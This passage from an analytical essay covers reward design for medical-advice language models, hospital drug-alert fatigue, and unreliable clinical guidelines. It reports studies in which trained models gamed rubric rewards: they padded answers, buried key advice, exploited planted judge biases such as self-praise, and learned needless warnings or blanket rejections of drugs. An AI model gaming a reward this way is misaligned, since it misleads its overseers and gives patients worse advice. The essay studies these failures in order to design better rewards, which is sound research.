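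The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B with a summed rubric reward. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had written and that training didn't use (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to get medical help must not be buried in a long answer.

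The experimenters also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward:

| Edit | Summed criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rephrasing alone changed an answer's reward by about one point, so the last two changes in the middle column are no larger than noise. Under the summed reward, a policy could remove the key advice, name an extra item and still get a higher total reward.

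ProRubric, the proposed remedy, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria, and each group has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the credit. If a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy independently meets each of the two hard ones 20% of the time, then improving on the easy one raises the expected reward 0.12 times (3 × 0.2 × 0.2) as much as it would if the criteria were summed. If the policy met the hard ones 90% of the time, the same improvement would raise it 2.43 times as much as in a sum. An easy warning therefore adds a lot of reward only when the rest of the advice is usually right.

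| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which supports the claim that summing them does harm. But the policy trained with ProRubric remained well below the untrained model, so the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may matter too. Its answers also averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 before training. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so extra material can still raise the reward.

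Fine-tuning the same model on example answers, without a reward, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and slightly higher coverage than ProRubric on the main HealthBench test. It lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it. For a developer who mainly wants suitable advice, good examples may be a better starting point than a repaired rubric. However, a judge model produced all the appropriateness scores, and no clinician rated the trained models' answers.

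### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's preferences the policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions by planting one preference at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × [answer contains the planted feature]

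and tracked the rubric score separately. For HealthBench prompts, the results were:

| Planted feature | Odds ratio with good answers | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8. In each of the three hacked runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. A fourth feature, a strict output format, didn't lead to hacking on these prompts.

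The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers early in training. A value above 1 means that good answers contained it more often than poor ones did. The policy discovered features with higher odds ratios sooner, and the same pattern held in three runs on a different dataset. Six runs are few, but the result suggests that a policy would probably discover a judge's preference for warnings early, because good medical answers often contain warnings and any language model can write "check with your pharmacist". Wang and colleagues didn't test that preference.

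### Making needless warnings cost something

The direct remedy is to penalise each needless warning by setting f above 0. The grader then has to establish that a warning is needless, which a missing database entry doesn't do. The penalty can also discourage warnings about rare risks. Khosravi and colleagues attribute poor results on rare categories, such as body weight and tobacco, to their penalty for wrongly marked categories. Those two had only 12 and 8 test cases, so the evidence is thin, but the threshold is another reason to expect the effect. A policy that can't tell which patients have a rare risk estimates a low probability for all of them, so it gives no warning.

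Making m depend on severity would help. With f at 1, setting m to 19 for a contraindicated combination would give a threshold of 5%, and setting it to 1 for a minor interaction would give 50%. But databases often disagree about severity, so the thresholds would depend on which database was used.

A penalty for unnecessary warnings works only if the training data include safe patients whom the policy is likely to warn about, such as MedGuardBench's near-miss cases. Good near misses take a lot of work to produce because someone has to confirm that each patient is safe. Training on them may also not carry over to real records, since the models that Khosravi and colleagues trained this way still flagged most of the safe real patients.

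A limit on the number of warnings needs no labels. The developer might allow three per answer, which would prevent the 20 warnings in the earlier example, but patients with more than three serious dangers would not be warned about all of them. The grader would also have to count dangers instead of sentences. Otherwise, the policy could write one sentence about the stomach, kidneys, heart and blood pressure. A limit on length is a poor substitute. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness.

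A reward for ranking gives more credit to a serious warning that comes early. One simple version divides each danger's severity by its position in the answer and adds up the results. With made-up severities of 3 for bleeding, 2 for kidney damage and 0 for a generic warning, three answers to the 71-year-old would score:

| Order of warnings | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, kidneys | 3 + 2/2 | 4.0 |
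| Bleeding, kidneys, generic | 3 + 2/2 + 0 | 4.0 |
| Generic, bleeding, kidneys | 0 + 3/2 + 2/3 | 2.2 |

Scoring how an answer ranks dangers would discourage a policy from burying the bleeding risk, but it wouldn't penalize a needless warning at the end. For the 30-year-old, who has no dangers to rank, an answer with ten needless warnings scores the same as one with none. The reward still needs a penalty for extra warnings or a limit on their number, and the developer has to decide whether bleeding is worse than kidney damage for a given patient.

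Grading the recommended action removes much of the incentive to warn. The answer to the 71-year-old earns credit for recommending paracetamol, and the answer to the 30-year-old earns credit for allowing ibuprofen. A generic warning that leaves the recommendation unchanged earns nothing, while telling the 30-year-old to avoid ibuprofen loses credit. This method requires knowing the right action for each patient, which is much harder to look up than an interacting pair. The grader also has to penalize unnecessary referrals and tests, because "ask your doctor first" seems acceptable for almost anyone. Some warnings are useful even though they don't change the recommendation. A patient who must take two interacting drugs still needs to know the signs of bleeding, so the developer would have to reward a few such warnings separately.

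### If a missed danger is worse than a needless warning

One objection to all these remedies is that a missed interaction can kill, while a needless warning usually wastes a few seconds of reading. Doshi's severity scale similarly rates a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary trip to the emergency room. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for screening medical answers, goes further and counts an answer as safe only if the available information supports that judgement. If missing or conflicting information leaves a material safety concern open, the correct label is "unsafe".

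That rule may suit a screening tool that passes doubtful answers to a person. If it were used to reward advice, the policy could learn to warn whenever a prompt was short, which is also the problem with assuming the worst about every unmentioned fact.

The objection is a good reason to make m much larger than f, but not to set f to 0. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a needless warning, the threshold for warning is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The policy should then warn about many dangers that turn out not to apply, and a developer who accepts the ratio shouldn't count those warnings as failures. But if the chance of danger is only 0.1%, a warning still does more harm than good at that ratio.

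The value of f also depends on what the patient does after reading the warning. Doshi cites a study of patients on newer anticoagulants in which blood-clot events rose from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years when patients interrupted the drug. Some may have stopped because they were already ill, so the interruption may not explain the whole increase. Still, a needless warning that frightens the 71-year-old into stopping his warfarin could do as much harm as a missed interaction. The value of f should therefore be large for a warning likely to make someone stop an essential drug and small for one such as "Watch for unusual bruising."

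With a fixed f, the tenth needless warning also carries the same penalty as the first. If each extra warning makes the patient more likely to skip the rest, the penalty should rise with the number already in the answer. How steeply it should rise is unknown. Doshi describes the lack of patient-facing evidence on contraindication warnings as a research gap and relies on studies of clinicians who override drug alerts. Until someone measures the effect on patients, a developer can train with several values of f and report the recall and false-alarm rate for each, so clinicians can see how many needless warnings come with each additional danger detected.

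## What hospital drug alerts show about too many warnings

Hospitals dealt with needless drug warnings long before language models gave medical advice. An electronic prescribing system checks each new order against the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor about any listed interaction. It also logs whether the doctor changed the order, so researchers can study how doctors responded to millions of warnings.

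### How an interaction alert works

Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen for the 71-year-old, whose record lists warfarin. The system finds the pair in its database and shows an alert. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert describes the interaction and its possible harm, and often advises the doctor to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop a drug. If the alert is interruptive, the doctor must respond before continuing. The doctor can cancel the order, or override the alert and let the order through unchanged.

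Some alerts are hard to use. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, where alerts appeared only when a doctor tried to sign all the orders from a session. A single order could set off as many as 21 alerts, all in the same font and colour. Each interaction alert showed only the categories of the two drugs, so the doctor had to click again to learn which drugs they were and how severe the interaction was.

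*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that alerts appear so often partly because publishers rate each interaction without the patient's clinical details. The prescribing system may lack those details too. One common drug can also cause many alerts. In a study cited in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, more than half of the interaction alerts were for ondansetron, a nausea drug, combined with drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians overrode 96.5% of these alerts.

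Alerts also repeat. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For a typical clinician, 32% of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Patients on many drugs also set off more alerts, because adding an eleventh drug creates ten new pairs to check. At two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, including alerts about allergies and duplicate drugs.

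### Why most alerts are false when serious harm is rare

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few prescriptions are dangerous. Suppose 2% of 10,000 prescriptions, or 200, are dangerous. A check with 95% recall flags 190 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it also flags 980 of the 9,800 safe prescriptions. Only 190 of the 1,170 alerts, or 16%, are then right. The general formula is

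share of alerts that are right = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × a)

where p is the share of prescriptions that are dangerous, r is the recall and a is the false-alarm rate. This share is the check's precision, also called its positive predictive value.

| Dangerous prescriptions | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 10,000 prescriptions | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 10% | 1,170 | 16% |
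| 2% | 100% | 10% | 1,180 | 17% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 288 | 66% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 1,850 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 10% | 1,043 | 5% |

Most of the prescriptions are safe, so false alarms on them outnumber correct alerts. Flagging every dangerous prescription would therefore barely improve precision, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would quadruple it.

A benchmark with many unsafe cases can hide this problem. After GRPO training, Khosravi and colleagues' Qwen3-4B flagged 95.5% of unsafe prescriptions and 12.9% of safe ones. At those rates, about 89% of its warnings would be right if 53% of prescriptions were unsafe, as in MedGuardBench, but only about 13% would be right if 2% were unsafe. The model's false-alarm rate was also much higher on real patients.

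Studies of real alerts also find that few require action. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Some of the others concerned real interactions that the doctor was already managing, so an alert can be correct and still not help the doctor.

### How often doctors override alerts

The usual figure for override rates comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*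 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. The most common reasons doctors at this hospital gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, the alert may have worked even though it appears in the log as an override. But a doctor in a hurry might choose "will monitor" just as an easy way to close the window.

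Doctors also override alerts they have read. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a Japanese hospital where doctors needed a password from a pharmacist to override an alert. The pharmacist explained the contraindication, but doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts.

Researchers disagree widely about how many overrides are justified. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 drug-interaction alert overrides in primary care to be appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent typical prescribing.

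Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 84%. (Their abstract gives the upper limit as 95%, but no study in their table reports that figure for interactions.) Two intensive care studies that both began in mid-2016 reported 0% and 82%. The gap probably reflects differences in the reviewers' criteria more than in the doctors' behaviour. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but each team developed its own criteria. A developer who wants to use this literature to estimate how many warnings are needless therefore needs to choose a standard first.

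### Whether more alerts cause doctors to miss important ones

A high override rate doesn't by itself show alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many pointless alerts that they start to dismiss important ones too. Doctors would also override most alerts if most alerts were wrong. Alert fatigue is still the usual explanation for high override rates, and some publications assume the link. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, for example, includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue, so a hospital with many justified overrides would appear to have the problem.

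Doctors may also override alerts because they distrust them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician reported no alert fatigue because the alerts were too poor to rely on. This clinician might ignore an important alert even on a day with few alerts.

Ancker and colleagues tested two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which a clinician can't pick out the important alert among many others. The other is desensitization, in which a clinician responds less and less to a particular alert as they keep seeing it. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening, and 326,203 drug alerts.

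The results for reminders supported the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so three extra reminders would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. The researchers found no sign of desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably already had the vaccine.

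The number of drug alerts per visit had no detectable effect on how often clinicians accepted them, but this result is inconclusive because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many alerts anyone saw, so other differences between the clinicians could explain part of the result for reminders.

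The earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues cite had mixed results. The 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. But in a study of warfarin interactions, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that trivial alerts cause doctors to miss serious ones.

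Hospitals that remove alerts provide a more direct test. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. The researchers compared the five months before and after. They used only orders that set off a single alert, so they could tell which alert the doctor was responding to.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
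|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts almost doubled, but doctors may not have been paying any more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same increase without any change in behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two severities in the earlier period. Acceptance of duplicate and allergy alerts didn't rise, though it should have if fewer interaction alerts had left doctors with more attention for them.

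Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston allows a better comparison because it tracked each severity separately. In March 2016, it hid its least severe interaction alerts, which halved the number that interrupted doctors. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of the middle group rose from 6.9% to 9.2%. The change in the mix of severities can't explain these increases, although something else may have changed over the same months. Fatigue therefore seems to have had a real but small effect here, since doctors still overrode about seven in eight of the most severe alerts.

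### What reduced the problem

One remedy is to tier alerts by severity, so that a severe interaction looks different from a minor one and is harder to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service, only one of which tiered its alerts. Over a year and 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other.

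Compliance with the most severe alerts was 100% at the hospital with tiered alerts and 34% at the other. But the tiered system blocked these orders completely, so the 100% doesn't measure how much attention doctors paid. The comparison for moderately severe alerts, 29% against 10%, is more informative because it doesn't depend on that block, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide that presents these results, suggests that reduced alert fatigue likely explains the difference, but the study didn't test this.

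The Boston hospital's experience also suggests that presentation matters. In 2015, it replaced its own tiered system with a commercial one, and interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Doctors accepted a smaller share of alerts even for the same pairs of drugs. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. The new system showed alerts later in the process and in batches that doctors could override with one click. When half of the alerts were later hidden, acceptance rose by only a few percentage points, so these changes in presentation probably mattered more than the number of alerts.

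Expert panels can also decide which alerts don't need to interrupt doctors. Phansalkar and colleagues did this in 2013 by examining 4,077 drug pairs that had caused 158,794 alerts in six months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*. They looked for frequently overridden, low-priority interactions that a system could show without stopping the doctor. In Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, a panel at one medical centre reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99. Such lists reduce interruptions, but they treat every patient with a given drug pair alike.

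A program could instead learn from doctors' past responses which alerts to hide. That would spare the panel the work, but the program would also learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes. If a developer had used the 496 overrides in the primary care study as examples of needless warnings, nearly a third of the labels would have been wrong. The same problem would arise if a developer used override logs to decide which warnings a language model's reward should penalize.

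Filters that use laboratory values address a cause of false alarms more directly. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found that switching off an interaction alert across a whole hospital was problematic, because doctors' knowledge varied and some departments monitored patients more routinely than others. They suggested testing alerts that interrupt only when nobody is measuring the relevant blood levels or the results are outside limits. For example, an alert about a drug that raises potassium could interrupt only if the patient's potassium was high or nobody had measured it.

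Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, show how much an alert can gain from the patient's record, although their method doesn't use an interaction database. It estimates how probable an order was, given the patient's laboratory results, drugs and procedures, from the records of earlier patients:

anomaly score = 1 − probability of this order for a patient in this state

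The system alerts only if the order still looks unusual a day later. For patients recovering from heart surgery, experts judged 25% to 66% of alerts useful, depending on how unusual the order was. That is high compared with one alert in 11, but it applies to a different kind of alert and a narrow group of patients. The system may also flag an unusual order that is right for an unusual patient, or miss a mistake because it is common.

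### A field experiment with warnings that don't interrupt

*Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in India in 2022 that tested warnings doctors did not have to respond to. It covered about 1,700 doctors who worked alone in clinics and used the same prescribing software. For 473 of them, chosen at random, the software began to highlight major drug interactions in red as they wrote a prescription, with an explanation at the bottom of the screen. The other doctors saw no interaction warnings.

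The outcome was the number of listed major interactions each doctor prescribed per day. It fell from 2.16 to 1.98 in the group with warnings and stayed at about 2.45 in the control group. The adjusted reduction was 8.6% and remained similar throughout the month. Doctors prescribed as many drugs as before and saw no fewer patients, so the warnings don't appear to have slowed them down.

The reduction is modest, since more than 90% of the listed interactions remained. The control group had no alerts, so the experiment can't show whether quiet warnings work better than interruptive ones. It also didn't measure harm to patients. Shao and colleagues estimate that the warnings could save 134 lives a year, but they extrapolated this from the fall in listed interactions, some of which may have been justified.

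Shao and colleagues also conclude that doctors learned to avoid interactions before any warning appeared. They base this on a fall in interactions among prescriptions that doctors had not corrected. But this comparison leaves out corrected prescriptions from the group with warnings and keeps similar ones in the control group, so it could show a fall even if nobody had learned anything. The timing is better evidence of learning, because the fall became clear only after about five days.

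### How far the comparison with language models goes

Database publishers and hospitals risk blame if they omit a warning, while doctors lose time reading needless ones. A reward that penalizes missed warnings but not needless ones gives a language model the same incentive to warn too much. The predictive-value calculation also applies to the model. If few patients who ask about ibuprofen have a reason to avoid it, most of the model's warnings will be needless, even if it has high recall and a fairly low false-alarm rate.

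The parallel is closest for a model that answers clinicians' questions all day, because they could see the same cautions dozens of times. The 71-year-old might ask about his knee only once, so he is unlikely to get used to the warnings. But a single answer could still overload him. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when there were more of them per visit, and doctors inappropriately overrode more warfarin alerts when trivial alerts appeared alongside them. The patient could similarly miss a warning about bleeding among nine generic ones, though results from doctors at a prescribing screen may not apply to a patient reading a paragraph.

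A patient is also less able than a doctor to judge a warning. Doctors often override an alert because they plan to monitor the patient or adjust the dose. The 71-year-old can't order his own blood test, and he may not know whether a warning about two of his drugs applies at his dose. He might ignore it, call a pharmacist or stop taking one of the drugs.

A needless warning could do far more harm when it goes to a patient instead of a doctor, because the patient may stop taking a drug they need. In the earlier example, the check flagged 190 dangerous prescriptions and 980 safe ones. If those warnings went directly to patients and 5% of the people with a false alarm stopped a drug they needed, 49 people would lose treatment, a substantial harm to weigh against the 190 dangers flagged. A doctor who overrode the same 980 alerts would lose time, but the patients would keep their treatment.

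The 5% is made up, and the real figure can't be worked out from override rates. *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* argues that warnings about interactions with no proven effect on patients can lead to underuse of safe and effective drugs, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

A trial could measure this by giving people the same advice about ibuprofen with one, five or fifteen warnings. It would need to record whether they remember the bleeding risk, which painkiller they choose and whether they would change any of their regular drugs. Counting only how many people avoid ibuprofen would make the longest list look safest, even if some of those people also stopped their warfarin.

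## Guidelines that are ambiguous, in conflict or out of date

A grader that checks advice against a guideline needs one clear, current answer for the patient, but guidelines don't always give one. The wording may leave the decision to the reader, a second guideline may recommend the opposite, the recommendation may rest mostly on opinion, or newer evidence may have overturned it. The grader still returns a score in these cases, and the policy learns from it.

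### Words without a threshold

Suppose a guideline includes the instruction "consider a lower dose in frail patients". A program can't apply this to the 71-year-old until someone decides what counts as frail. It also can't determine whether an answer that keeps the usual dose violates the guideline, because a doctor can consider a lower dose and decide against it.

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study by Grol and colleagues in which Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35%. The lower figure is probably less reliable, since it is harder to judge whether a doctor has followed a vague recommendation.

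Clinicians also disagree about what the verbs in a guideline require them to do. *To neutrally offer or strongly recommend?* describes a discussion among Norwegian general practitioners about a guideline that strongly recommends offering some pregnant women a glucose tolerance test. One doctor thought he only had to make the test available to women who wanted it, while others thought all the women covered by the guideline should have it. The answer "you can have a test if you'd like one" would earn full reward only under the first doctor's reading.

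Labels for the strength of a recommendation cause similar trouble. In a survey of German-speaking specialists and medical students, *Evidence-informed language* found that "strong" recommendations had a fairly consistent effect on how often people intended to give a treatment, but intentions varied widely for "weak" ones. Health professionals interviewed for *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* took "weak" to mean "no better than a random recommendation", and a sentence explaining the term didn't help. A rater or judge model could misread "weak" in the same way.

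A developer can reduce the ambiguity by sorting verbs into levels of obligation. *More Guidelines than states*, a comparison of US guidance on lead screening, uses the levels "must", "should" and "consider". A grader could then penalize an answer that does not follow a "should" recommendation, but accept either choice under a "consider" recommendation if the answer mentions the option and gives a reason. The term "frail" also needs a cutoff, such as a score on a frailty scale. The developer should record this cutoff as their own addition, because the policy will learn it as if it were part of the guideline.

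Benchmarks can leave this problem untested. For example, *MedGUIDE* excludes decision trees with ambiguous endings, so a policy can score well on it without ever interpreting a vague recommendation.

### Treatments that the evidence supports only in part

A recommendation can be clear and still fit a patient only partly. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, tested whether language models recognize such cases. They invented 500 patients with lung cancer, each with a proposed drug that targets a genetic change in the tumour. The model had to choose one of four labels:

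| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | The drug suits the tumour and the patient, and the record contains the facts needed to judge |
| Partially supported | The drug suits the tumour, but something about the patient calls for an oncologist's review |
| Unsupported | The drug lacks evidence for this tumour |
| Insufficient information | The record lacks a critical fact |

In the 60 partially supported cases, the patient was often very ill, for example spending more than half the day in bed or a chair, or had already had many treatments. The instructions defined "partially supported" and gave the threshold for illness, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still mislabelled 83.3% to 100% of these cases across four kinds of prompt. With a checklist, GPT-4o called 31 of them supported and 29 unsupported. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

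A rule-based program mislabelled only 6.7%, but Ashrafi and colleagues built the program and the test cases from the same evidence and definitions. The result therefore mainly shows that a program can apply the rules it was given.

Experts also found the boundaries difficult. Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases, most of them chosen because the AI systems had disagreed on them. One oncologist matched every reference label and the other matched 34. In seven of their 16 disagreements, one wanted a missing fact before judging, while the other thought the genetic evidence was enough. Three more concerned crizotinib, which is approved but may not be the best choice.

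A reward like the study's overall Safety Score could hide this failure. Most of the score's terms give credit for any label except "supported", so a system that called every drug unsupported would score at least 80 out of 100. GPT-4o with the checklist scored 90.1 without recognizing any partially supported cases. A policy trained on that score could learn to reject drugs that might help some patients.

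### Guidelines that collide in one patient

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many older patients have several. In 2005, Boyd and colleagues applied guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease. According to *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity*, under the combined guidelines she would take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day and have 14 other treatments, such as diets, exercise and self-monitoring.

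A reward that gave a point for each recommendation followed would favour following all of them. Subtracting a penalty for interactions would help only a little. Twelve drugs make 66 pairs, and counting the pairs listed as interacting doesn't show which drug matters least to the patient. Boyd and colleagues were writing about schemes that pay doctors for meeting guidelines, which give doctors the same incentive.

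Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, looked systematically for conflicts in 12 guidelines from NICE, which writes national guidance for England. They checked the drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes, heart failure and depression against 11 other common conditions and the drugs for those conditions. *Advancing multimorbidity management in primary care* puts the number of potentially serious conflicts between a recommended drug and another disease at 48.

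The reward can therefore depend on which guideline the grader retrieves. For the 71-year-old's knee, guidance on osteoarthritis might support an anti-inflammatory tablet, while guidance on kidney disease warns against it. A grader should search the guidelines for every condition in the patient's profile, not just the one in the question. When the guidelines conflict, there may be no trial to settle the matter, because the trials behind guidelines often exclude patients with several conditions (*The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*).

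### One patient, two countries

Guidelines for the same disease can also conflict. Suppose the 71-year-old's kidney disease is chronic and his blood pressure is repeatedly 134/84. US guidance recommends drug treatment for people with chronic kidney disease at 130/80 or higher, but NICE's clinic threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure is 140/90. "Start a blood pressure drug" therefore earns full reward when graded against the US guidance and none when graded against NICE's.

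Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured how well models adapt to such differences. They compared the US and international editions of 82 topics in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and wrote 731 cases in which the right answer differs. Seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. The models sometimes used British terms while applying US thresholds, so a wrong answer could look local. Giving the models the right edition cut the gap to 5.4 points.

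A grader with only US references would reward this habit, so the patient profile needs a country as well as an age and an eGFR. If the answer depends on the country and the prompt doesn't state it, the grader can reward the policy for asking.

### Recommendations with little evidence behind them

Even undisputed recommendations can have weak support. In 2019, Fanaroff and colleagues reviewed the evidence grades in then-current heart guidelines. The highest grade, which generally requires more than one randomized trial, applied to 8.5% of 2,930 recommendations from the main US cardiology societies and 14.2% of 3,399 from the European society. The lowest grade, which includes expert opinion, applied to 41.5% of the US recommendations and 54.8% of the European ones.

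A more recent review, *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*, found that half of the guidelines it examined allowed or used expert opinion. In that half, about a third of the recommendations rested on expert opinion or on an evidence level that includes it.

A guideline's wording doesn't reliably show when the evidence is weak. *Flying blind?* compared guidelines on monitoring chronic diseases. Among the NICE recommendations for which the reviewers found no direct evidence, 39 used the firm wording "should" and 10 used "consider". Doctors may then treat the advice as binding. *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society (ECAS)* objects that doctors feel obliged to follow recommendations however weak the data, and that courts use guidelines to judge them. A reward of 1 for following the guideline and 0 for anything else would also train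 a policy to follow recommendations regardless of the strength of the evidence.

### How quickly recommendations go out of date

The best-known estimate of how long guidelines stay current comes from Shekelle and colleagues, who in 2001 checked 17 guidelines from a US government agency against newer evidence. They estimated that more than a tenth would be out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years. They advised reassessing guidelines every three years.

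Some references now change much faster. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ revised 283 of the US topics in the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, and an automated comparison found substantive clinical changes in 140 of them. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US guideline for the most common type of lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year.

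One of their examples shows how a revision can change treatment. A patient has a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the chest. Under the staging rules used until the end of 2024, this was stage IIIA, and surgery after drug treatment was an option. Since January 2025 it has been stage IIIB, which doctors commonly treat with chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. An answer key based on the old rules could reward a policy for recommending an operation that is unlikely to help.

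### Metformin before and after 2016

A revision can also replace the measurement that a rule depends on. Until 2016, the US label for metformin contraindicated it in men with a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more and in women with 1.4 or more. The FDA then required labels to use estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) instead. Creatinine comes mostly from muscle, so the same reading can mean good kidney function in a younger man and poor function in an older woman, and the eGFR formula adjusts for age and sex.

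These are three patients with type 2 diabetes, with eGFR calculated by the 2021 version of the formula:

| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | eGFR | Old creatinine limits | Current label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50, takes metformin | 1.5 | 56 | Stop | May continue |
| The 71-year-old, if he takes metformin | 1.72 | 42 | Stop | Weigh the benefits and risks of continuing |
| Woman of 78, not yet on metformin | 1.3 | 42 | May start | Starting not recommended |

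A grader using the old text would give 1 to an answer that tells the 50-year-old to stop metformin and 0 to one that tells him to continue. Training on these rewards would teach the policy to advise stopping a useful drug that he can take safely.

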